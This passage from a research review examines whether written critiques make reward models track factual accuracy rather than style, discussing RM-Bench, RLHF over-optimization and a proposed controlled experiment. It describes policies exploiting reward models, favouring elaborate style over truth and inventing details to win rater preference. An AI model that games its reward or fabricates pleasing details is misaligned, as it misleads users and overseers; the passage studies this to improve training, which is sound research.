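So the claim about accuracy has good support. It also doesn't seem to require a written reason for every pair. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, combined 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs that had human critiques with 48,000 pairs from other sources that had only labels. From the critiques, a helper model learned to write a checklist of points that a good judgment of any given pair should cover. A second helper marked each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points in those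 three groups, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A misstated point therefore lowers the score more than an omitted one. With three points matched out of four, the score is 0.86 if the fourth is missing and 0.75 if it is incorrect. Wang and colleagues treat these two cases alike. On seven benchmarks and with two base models, the reward models trained this way outperformed versions trained only on labels and versions trained with the two earlier methods for rewarding reasons. The method based on rationale consistency could use only the 12,000 pairs with critiques, a fifth of the data.

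All three projects got their human-written training critiques from HelpSteer3, which used paid specialists and had strict rules against vague comments. Nobody has shown that hurried comments from ordinary crowdworkers would work as well.

### Critiques written by a model

Language models can also supply the critiques. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a model comment briefly on each answer. They then trained a conventional reward model, using the usual loss for preference labels, to score each answer with its comment attached.

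Adding critiques from GPT-4 Turbo to 5,000 human preference labels raised reward models' average accuracy on a standard benchmark by 16 points for one base model and 14 for another. The reward model trained on these labels and critiques did better than one trained on 200,000 labels without critiques, so each pair with a good critique was as useful as at least 40 without. With critiques from a weaker model, Command R+, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 without critiques.

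The advantage of critiques depended heavily on the amount of training data, the base model and the model that wrote the critiques. With critiques from Command R+, it had almost disappeared by 200,000 pairs. A reward model built on a model that had already had preference training did best overall without critiques, and critiques from the small Llama 2 chat model lowered average accuracy for the weakest base model.

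The reward model also needs a new critique for every answer it scores. The information it uses to judge whether antibiotics cure colds could therefore come entirely from the critic, which might be wrong. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that critiques can contain made-up claims. They didn't train a policy with these reward models, so their results measure accuracy, not robustness.

### Subtle errors in attractive answers

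To test whether a reward model's scores depend on factual accuracy, researchers have to separate accuracy from presentation, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) do in *RM-Bench*. For the chat category, they selected questions about factual knowledge, had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each, and then prompted it to insert a factual error. Human annotators checked that the correct answers were right and that the altered ones were wrong.

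A one-word factual error can leave a reward model's score almost unchanged. One correct answer explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. A false version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which gives each an almost equal chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. A third answer repeated the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. It scored 4.66, higher than the shorter, correct answer.

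RM-Bench presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per question.

| Comparison | Style of the two answers | A judge that follows style alone |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 of 9) | The correct answer has the more elaborate style | 100% |
| Normal (3 of 9) | Both have the same style | 50% |
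| Hard (3 of 9) | The incorrect answer has the more elaborate style | 0% |

A reward model that judged only facts would score the same on easy, normal and hard comparisons. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best overall of nearly 40 reward models in 2024, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. It had clearly learned something about substance, but on hard comparisons, a more elaborate style in the wrong answer was enough to bring its accuracy below chance.

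Scoring each aspect separately didn't solve the problem either. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gives one score for correctness and another for verbosity, but its correctness scores clearly separated good answers from bad only in the safety category. In math and code, the scores for good and bad answers overlapped heavily. This result counts only against this model, since other per-aspect rewards can use better checks of correctness.

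Some evidence suggests that these scores matter for the finished policy. Among four reward models, those that did better on hard chat comparisons produced policies whose ratings depended less on length and formatting. Across math, code and safety tasks, the correlation between a reward model's RM-Bench score and its policy's performance was 0.55 ($p = 0.07$), which is only suggestive.

The headline RM-Bench result for training on reasons, 87.1%, is an average over chat, math, code and safety. Only the chat category tests factual errors in ordinary answers. In that category, Wang and colleagues' larger model rose from 68.7% with verdicts alone to 74.9% with reasons, and their smaller model rose from 72.3% to 75.7%. For the larger model, math and safety hardly changed, so nearly all of the overall gain came from chat and code.

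This is the best evidence that reasons shift a reward model toward facts, although the chat category has fewer than 200 questions. The reported score also averages the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so it can't show whether the model became better at spotting errors, which would improve results on all three, or only less biased toward formatting, which would mainly improve results on the hard ones. Human reasons aren't the only way to raise the score. Principles-Qwen32B, a reward model that judges answers against explicit principles, reached 80.4% in the same category.

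### What the reasons mention

The reasons themselves changed much more than the verdicts. Wang and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label common flaws in each reason.

| Type of reason | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns only style | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
| Praises one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
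| Cites specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |

Training on verdicts, the usual method, seems to have made the model check less carefully, since remarks about style received the same reward. Training on reasons prevented this, but the share of style-only reasons ended up roughly where it had started. The large difference between the two trained models therefore comes mostly from the damage caused by training on verdicts.

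A reward model can also write about facts while its verdict depends on something else, much as people in the choice-blindness experiment gave fluent reasons for answers they had rejected. The training reward gave no credit for vague reasons, so the drop in vague reasons is partly a result of that training. The RM-Bench scores are stronger evidence because they depend on the verdicts.

A specific reason can match a human point and still be false. For example, a user asks how to stop futurize, a tool that converts Python 2 code to Python 3, from adding certain imports. The raters treated the option in the first answer as incorrect or nonexistent, and the option in the second as real but undocumented. The reward model trained on reasons wrote that the first option exists but does something else, and that the second doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues count both of the model's reasons as matches.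 The model criticized the same options as the raters, but the model and the raters can't both be right about whether the second option exists.

Splitting the comments into points can lose facts too. In another case, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. One rater pointed out that Hurd's first name is Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this from the list of points as extraneous, so a reward model that made the same correction would get no credit for it.

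These cases show that the method depends on its raters. A reward model trained to match their reasons learns to judge responses by what they noticed, and HelpSteer3's raters put following instructions ahead of factual accuracy. The model would also learn any false belief the raters shared and pass it to the policy through the scalar reward.

### Staying accurate while the policy trains

A reward model that does well on a fixed test can still fail in RLHF, because training changes the answers it has to judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, give an approximate formula for how much one step of training improves a policy:

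$$\Delta J \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\,A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)\big]$$

$J$ is the average score an expert gives the policy's answers, and $\eta$ is the step size. $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the reward model's score for an answer minus its average score for answers to the same prompt. Quality rises if the reward model and the expert tend to give higher scores to the same answers among those the policy now writes.

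Suppose an expert gives the three antibiotics answers 5 points for A (true and rude), 1 for B (false and kind) and 9 for C (true and kind). A reward model that scores only how comforting an answer is gives them 0, 3 and 2. Early in training, the policy writes A and C equally often. The reward model scores C 2 points higher than A, so $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is −1 for A and +1 for C, and the average in the formula is +2. Training at first improves the policy, but later the policy is always kind and writes B and C equally often. The reward model scores B 1 point higher than C, so the average is now −2. Further training on the same reward model then makes the answers worse, which is how over-optimization starts.

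Ye and Benton tested whether written judgments delay this. The policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In place of a human expert, they used a much stronger language model, Claude Opus 4.1, which wrote detailed comments on each story and then scored it out of 100. Training the policy directly on those scores raised them by 39 points but required a very large number of expert judgments. They wanted to get the same improvement from a cheaper reward model, also built from Qwen3-8B, with fresh expert judgments at intervals to correct it.

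They trained this reward model in several ways:

| What the reward model learned from | Expert judgments at the start, then per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full written judgments with scores | 20,000, then 10,000 | Recovered the whole improvement |
| Scores alone | 20,000, then 10,000 | Over-optimization within 200 steps in every round |
| Full written judgments with scores | 3,000, then 1,500 | Recovered about 80% |
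| Written comments without scores | 3,000, then 1,500 | Recovered about 80% |

With the larger dataset, the reward model trained on full judgments supported 800 steps of training per round. The one trained on scores alone improved sharply after each update with fresh data, but its agreement with the expert then fell again within a few hundred steps.

Perhaps more surprisingly, the last two rows show no measurable benefit from adding the expert's scores to the comments. To use comments without scores, the researchers showed each comment to the reward model, had it write its own judgment of the story, and then trained it to produce such judgments without seeing the comment. If the result holds for people, a developer could ask experts for written comments alone.

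Putting guidance from the comments in the reward model's prompt worked much less well than training the model on full judgments. On stories, grading instructions based on a few expert comments recovered at most 35% of the improvement. On a second task, writing plans for AI safety experiments, such instructions did no better than an ordinary grading prompt, while training on full judgments again recovered the whole improvement. The researchers didn't repeat the scores-only comparison on that task.

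These results support the claim about robustness, with several reservations. A language model stood in for the expert, and its comments are probably more thorough and consistent than a person's. Each method was run only once or twice, although the difference between written judgments and scores was much larger than the variation between runs. Short stories also contain few facts to get wrong, so the experiment shows that the reward model kept matching the expert's taste in fiction, but not that it can judge factual accuracy.

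Besides having different training data, the scores-only model also gave a score directly, while the others wrote a judgment first. Writing a judgment first might make a reward model harder to fool even without training on an expert's comments. A fairer control would write its own judgments but train only on the expert's scores, much like the verdicts-only model of Wang and colleagues.

Those researchers did use both of their reward models in RLHF, for 90 steps each. On a test of open-ended tasks, the policy's creative-writing score rose from 41.1% to 62.0% with the verdicts-only reward model and to 69.1% with the one trained on reasons. On difficult general prompts, it rose from 12.6% to 19.1% and 21.2% respectively, but the margins of error for the last two scores overlap. Since both reward models wrote before judging, this is better evidence that the human reasons themselves helped the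 policy. But the researchers reported results only for the finished policies, so we can't tell whether either reward model would have stayed useful for longer under further training. They also didn't separately measure whether the policies' facts stayed intact.

A richer training target can provide some robustness even if it contains no reasons. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues trained a reward model on ordinary preference pairs to rewrite the rejected answer as the chosen one and to leave the chosen answer unchanged. During RLHF, the policy's tokens get +1 until its answer departs from the reward model's rewrite. After that, each token that the reward model wouldn't have written gets −1, and the rest get 0.

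In a summarization task where the longer answer was chosen 61% of the time, RLHF with a conventional reward model made a small policy's summaries 10% longer, while the rewriting model made them only 1% longer. In a safety task, the conventional reward model pushed the policy toward refusing everything, and the rewriting model largely avoided this. Across three tasks, GPT-4 preferred the rewriting method's answers 76.9% of the time on average.

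The method handles length and refusals better, but nothing in it separates facts from framing. If the rater preferred B to A, the reward model learns to turn A, which is rude but true, into B, which is kind but false. It would penalize A starting at the first word, "No", and could go on to penalize "Colds are viral".

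## An experiment that could decide the question

To compare written reasons with labels and scores, researchers would have to train models on the same judgments with and without reasons, then measure facts and framing separately. No published study appears to have done this. The closest attempt, by Just and colleagues, had no group trained on ratings for each aspect and no measure of framing apart from overall win rates and answer length. They also tested shuffled reasons only by win rate, so their effect on factual recall is unknown.

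### Four kinds of answer

The researchers start with several thousand facts that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a particular novel. The starting model should already get most of them right, because it can't lose knowledge it never had. Many should also be obscure, because training could probably disrupt the recall of obscure facts more easily. Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models store obscure facts nearly as often as popular ones but recall them much less often, with a gap that often exceeds 25%.

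Each fact gets four answers like those in the antibiotics example: A is true and dismissive, B is false and kind, C is true and kind, and D is false and dismissive. The true and false versions differ in a single claim, and the two framings of each version contain the same information. *Style Over Substance* (2023) set a precedent by having GPT-4 write correct answers, answers with planted errors such as invented names or wrong numbers, and answers in the style of someone still learning English. GPT-4 sometimes left out the errors, so the researchers reviewed every answer by hand. Crowdworkers, experts and language models judged each pair in both orders, which keeps a habit of favoring the first answer from affecting the results. As a further check, a judge model like the one Yamamoto and Kawahara used could sort the pairs into those that differ in fact and those that differ only in style,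 with people checking a sample of its verdicts.

The choice of pairs matters as much as what raters write about them. Written reasons are most likely to help when every pair compares A with B, and least likely when all six possible pairs appear equally often. The experiment therefore needs one dataset of mostly A–B pairs and one balanced dataset.

For each pair, a rater chooses an answer, then rates both answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for framing, and then writes what was right or wrong with each. The instructions require raters to include any fault they find in the chosen answer. The rating rules in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) are a good model because they separate correctness from formatting and count a misleading or incomplete answer as less correct. They also include an instruction to search the internet when unsure. Here, each pair would instead go to one rater with a reliable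 source for the fact and one without, to show how much the results depend on what raters know.

### Four training groups

Four copies of the same model train on the same pairs and labels. All four use the loss from Just and colleagues, which combines DPO with learning to write a text about each pair. Only that text differs between the copies.

| Group | Example of the text |
|---|---|
| Labels only | "The rater chose B." |
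| Labels and ratings | "A: accuracy 5, framing 1. B: accuracy 1, framing 5." |
| Labels and reasons | "B is friendlier, but it is wrong. A has the facts right." |
| Labels and shuffled reasons | A comment some rater wrote about a different pair |

Comparing the ratings group with the labels group shows the effect of judging accuracy and framing separately. Comparing the reasons group with the ratings group shows whether written comments add anything to the numbers. The reasons and shuffled-reasons groups train on the same comments, so comparing them shows whether it matters that a comment fits its pair.

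*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) shows why the shuffled group is necessary. The researchers gave two language models feedback on software tests the models had written, then measured how many planted faults the tests caught. Placebo feedback, which scrambled the links between test inputs and faults, changed the score by −6.2 percentage points for one model and +3.2 for the other. Real feedback differed from the placebo by only +0.1 and −0.5 points. Without the placebo, the researchers might have concluded that accurate feedback hurt one model and helped the other.

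But shuffled reasons aren't a neutral control. In the experiment by Just and colleagues, a model trained on them lost nearly every comparison with the model trained on matching reasons, so learning to write irrelevant comments may itself do harm. If matching reasons beat shuffled ones but not plain labels, their only advantage may be avoiding that harm. A fifth group could train on the same generic comment for every pair. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used such a control, replacing each critique with a request to check the reasoning and redo it.

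All groups need the same loss because the loss can affect confidence. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Xie and colleagues found that training by imitation tends to leave models well calibrated, while DPO and reinforcement learning make them overconfident. If one group imitated revised answers and another used DPO, a difference in confidence might come from the loss rather than the written reasons.

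Supporters of well-designed scores could fairly object that nobody collects ratings to teach a model to write them. A second version of the experiment should therefore train reward models on each kind of feedback, with separate rewards for accuracy and framing in the ratings group. It should then train every policy with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What to hold equal

In the main comparison, every group gets the same number of pairs, because the question is what a reason adds to a given judgment. The reasons group therefore takes longer to annotate. If writing a comment takes three times as long as choosing an answer, as it did for Scheurer and colleagues' annotators, 5,000 pairs with comments take as long as 20,000 pairs with labels alone. An additional labels-only group with 20,000 pairs would show whether reasons are worth the extra time.

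Writing reasons might also make raters choose more carefully. The four main groups share one set of labels, so this can't create a difference between them, but it could make the labels-only group perform better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers could check by having other raters judge some of the same pairs without writing reasons.

The amount of training text is harder to equalize, since a comment is longer than a pair of ratings. Every group can take the same number of training steps, and averaging the text term over tokens keeps longer comments from counting more. The comparison between matching and shuffled reasons doesn't need this correction.

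Nobody should revise the answers, because a capable reviser could fix facts that the raters never mentioned. Written reasons can also bring in outside knowledge, as when a rater supplies a correct date that appears in neither answer. One version of the critique study dropped any criticism that contained the correct answer when the model's own solution didn't. A similar filter here would remove facts that appear in a comment but in neither answer. The final tests should also include facts that no training pair mentioned, to check whether any damage spreads to them.

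### What to measure

Every model, including the starting model, answers factual questions without documents or web access. As in Calderon and colleagues' work, each fact gets four differently worded questions, and the model answers each one eight times. The researchers run the test with thinking switched on and off, because thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models stored but couldn't recall directly. They also count badly formatted answers separately from wrong ones, because formatting can vary between identical training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times with the same data and settings, and one version left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

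To measure framing, the researchers put the relevant facts in the prompt and ask each model to write an answer for a user. Raters then compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. They see only pairs that passed a check for changed or missing claims, so differences in the models' factual knowledge can't affect the raters' preferences.

Stated confidence needs a separate test, because raters miss more errors in assertive answers and training on their judgments could reward certainty. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models self-consistent, describes a suitable method. The model estimates its chance of answering a question correctly, then answers it many times. A simple score is $(q-p)^2$, where $q$ is the estimate and $p$ is the share of correct answers. For a model that is right 60% of the time, an estimate of 60% scores 0 and one of 90% scores 0.09. The estimate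 should come before the answer because *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are overconfident when they assess answers they have already given.

If accuracy falls, the researchers also need to know whether the model still stores the missing facts. They can find out by running the passage-completion test from Calderon and colleagues before and after training.

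Classifiers trained on a model's hidden states are a less certain guide. Gekhman and colleagues found that hidden states contain much more knowledge than output probabilities do, but newer results conflict with this. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple read-out of hidden states in 12 models. On three multiple-choice knowledge tests, the read-out did worse than the model's own choice of answer in all 36 combinations of model and test, by 3.4 to 26 points. On TruthfulQA, it did better in 11 of the 12 models. The two studies used different kinds of question and different read-outs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

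A model can also appear to have lost knowledge when only its threshold for answering "yes" has shifted. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It always answered "yes", so it was right half the time. But it usually leaned more strongly toward "yes" for valid conclusions, and moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" raised accuracy to 81% without using hidden states. Preference training that made a model more agreeable could shift the threshold in the same way. Villuri and colleagues also found that ten features of the visible text predicted the correctness of ordinary generated answers at least as well as hidden states did. The researchers should therefore examine output probabilities before hidden states, and compare any hidden-state classifier with one that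 uses only the text.

### Measuring a reward model by rewriting answers

In the version with reward models, the researchers can also estimate how much each model's score depends on truth and on framing, which are the weights $a$ and $b$ in the two-weight reward. For the constructed answers, they can simply subtract A's score from C's to get the effect of kindness on the score of a true answer. The policy's own answers don't come in matched pairs, and comparing the average scores of its kind and dismissive answers would not isolate the effect of kindness, because the kind ones may also be longer or better spelled.

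Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, use a language model to create the missing partners. They want the average effect of one attribute on the reward,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, Y(1)) - R(x, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of an answer that differ only in having or lacking the attribute. The obvious approach is to have the language model rewrite an answer to change that attribute and nothing else, then compare the two scores. But language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. Reber and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel, an attribute a reward model should ignore. One review scored as follows:

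| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The original review scores 2 points lower than the first rewrite because of its typos, but comparing only these two would attribute the difference to the starting vowel. RATE has the language model rewrite the review again so that it starts with a vowel, then compares the two rewrites. Both are free of typos, so the estimated effect is $-5.6 - (-5.6) = 0$. If the original answer lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. RATE averages the differences over many answers. When Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews, the estimates from single rewrites became steadily worse, while RATE's stayed near zero.

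RATE assumes that unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's effect. Rewriting for tone could easily violate the first assumption, because a rewriter may add advice when making an answer kinder and cut it when making the answer curt. Those changes don't cancel, so RATE would count the advice's effect on the reward as part of the effect of kindness. The researchers should check that both rewrites contain the same claims. To measure the effect of truth, they should also give the rewriter the true and false claims, so that the result doesn't depend on the rewriter's own knowledge.

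### What each view predicts

Each group's training pairs fall into two sets. Truth decided the pairs in which raters chose A over B, or C over B. Framing decided the pairs in which they chose B over A, or C over A, unless a rater mistakenly believed B. Training a separate copy of the model on each set shows how far feedback on one quality changes the other. For labels alone, the results might look like this (the numbers in this table and the next are invented):

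| What decided the training pairs | Change in factual accuracy (points) | Change in framing win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | +5 | −6 |
| Framing | −4 | +12 |

The −6 and −4 are the cross-effects, which arise because each label applies to a whole answer. Ideal feedback would bring both to zero and leave the other two numbers unchanged.

A method can also avoid cross-effects by hardly changing the model. The researchers should therefore save each model at regular intervals and compare versions with the same improvement in framing, here 12 points. The three views then predict different losses of factual accuracy after training on pairs that framing decided:

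| View | Labels only | With ratings | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons separate facts from framing | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Well-designed scores do the same work | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Raters' reasons carry the same errors as their scores | −4 | −4 | −4 |

On all three views, shuffled reasons should preserve facts no better than labels do. If raters' errors are the main problem, giving raters a source should help more than changing the form of their feedback, and might cut all three losses in the last row to −1. If varied pairs can replace written reasons, the loss from labels alone should also shrink on the balanced dataset.

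The results may well be mixed, with reasons helping only when raters have a source. Labels alone might also cause no loss, as happened with gentle training on QuALITY. The experiment would then show that reasons had no loss to prevent under those conditions, but it couldn't show which remedy works best.

### How many questions and training runs

Small losses are hard to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for one answer per question amounts to

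$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\, V}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting and $V$ is the variance, across questions, of the difference between two models' scores. For a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

If accuracy falls from 60% to 58%, $\delta = 0.02$. If the two models answer different questions, $V = 0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.58 \times 0.42 = 0.4836$, and each model needs about 9,500 questions. If they answer the same questions, only the answers that change between right and wrong matter. If 6% of the answers change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, $V = 0.10 - 0.02^2 = 0.0996$, and about 1,950 questions are enough.

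The smaller number depends on how similar the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that $V$ is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. That would be 0.24 here, which requires about 4,700 questions. Copies of one model trained on the same pairs should agree more often than most models do, but a pilot study would have to confirm this. Four wordings of one question don't count as four independent questions. Miller found that accounting for related questions can more than triple standard errors, so it is safest to use about 1,950 separate facts.

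To claim that the facts survived, the researchers must decide in advance how large a change they would accept and then show that the real change is smaller, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends. Failing to find a loss isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one. If a tenth of answers change with no net loss, ruling out a change of 2 percentage points in either direction takes about 2,140 facts at 80% power. The paper also includes a comparison of a model with itself, which should show no difference, and a model with a known change, which the test should detect. Here, the known change could come from training a copy on false answers to some of the facts.

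Differences between training runs can matter more than the number of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos' three runs, which differed only in the random seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. With $\sigma$ for that standard deviation, the number of runs needed in each group is about

$$2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

Detecting a 2-point fall takes about four runs per group if $\sigma$ is 1 point, and 76 if it is 4.4. Running each group four times on two datasets, with two sets of raters and separate training for truth and framing, would take 128 runs, which is feasible only with a fairly small model. A first study could use just the A–B dataset and the raters who have sources, which would take 32 runs.

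With so many groups and measures, some differences will appear by chance. *evalci* (2026) re-analyzed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighboring models weren't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. So the researchers should name one main comparison before they start. The best choice is probably the one between reasons and ratings, measured by factual accuracy after feedback on framing.

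### Results that would look like success

If the model trained on reasons won more comparisons overall, it might only have become more pleasing. In one experiment from *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), 80 people made 400 choices between a false answer and a true but uninformative one, and picked the false one 273 times. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by inventing details.

Longer answers can look more thorough, and they can raise or lower measured accuracy even when the facts stored in the model haven't changed. The researchers should therefore ask for short answers in a fixed form to the factual questions and report accuracy alongside answer length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos went further and rejected any measure of model behavior that correlated with length.

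A more accurate reward model isn't enough either, especially if the test, unlike RM-Bench, doesn't vary style and correctness separately. Even a RATE estimate showing that a reward model rewards truth more than before wouldn't establish that the policy keeps facts intact, because, as Reber and colleagues point out, it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects the behavior of a policy trained on it.
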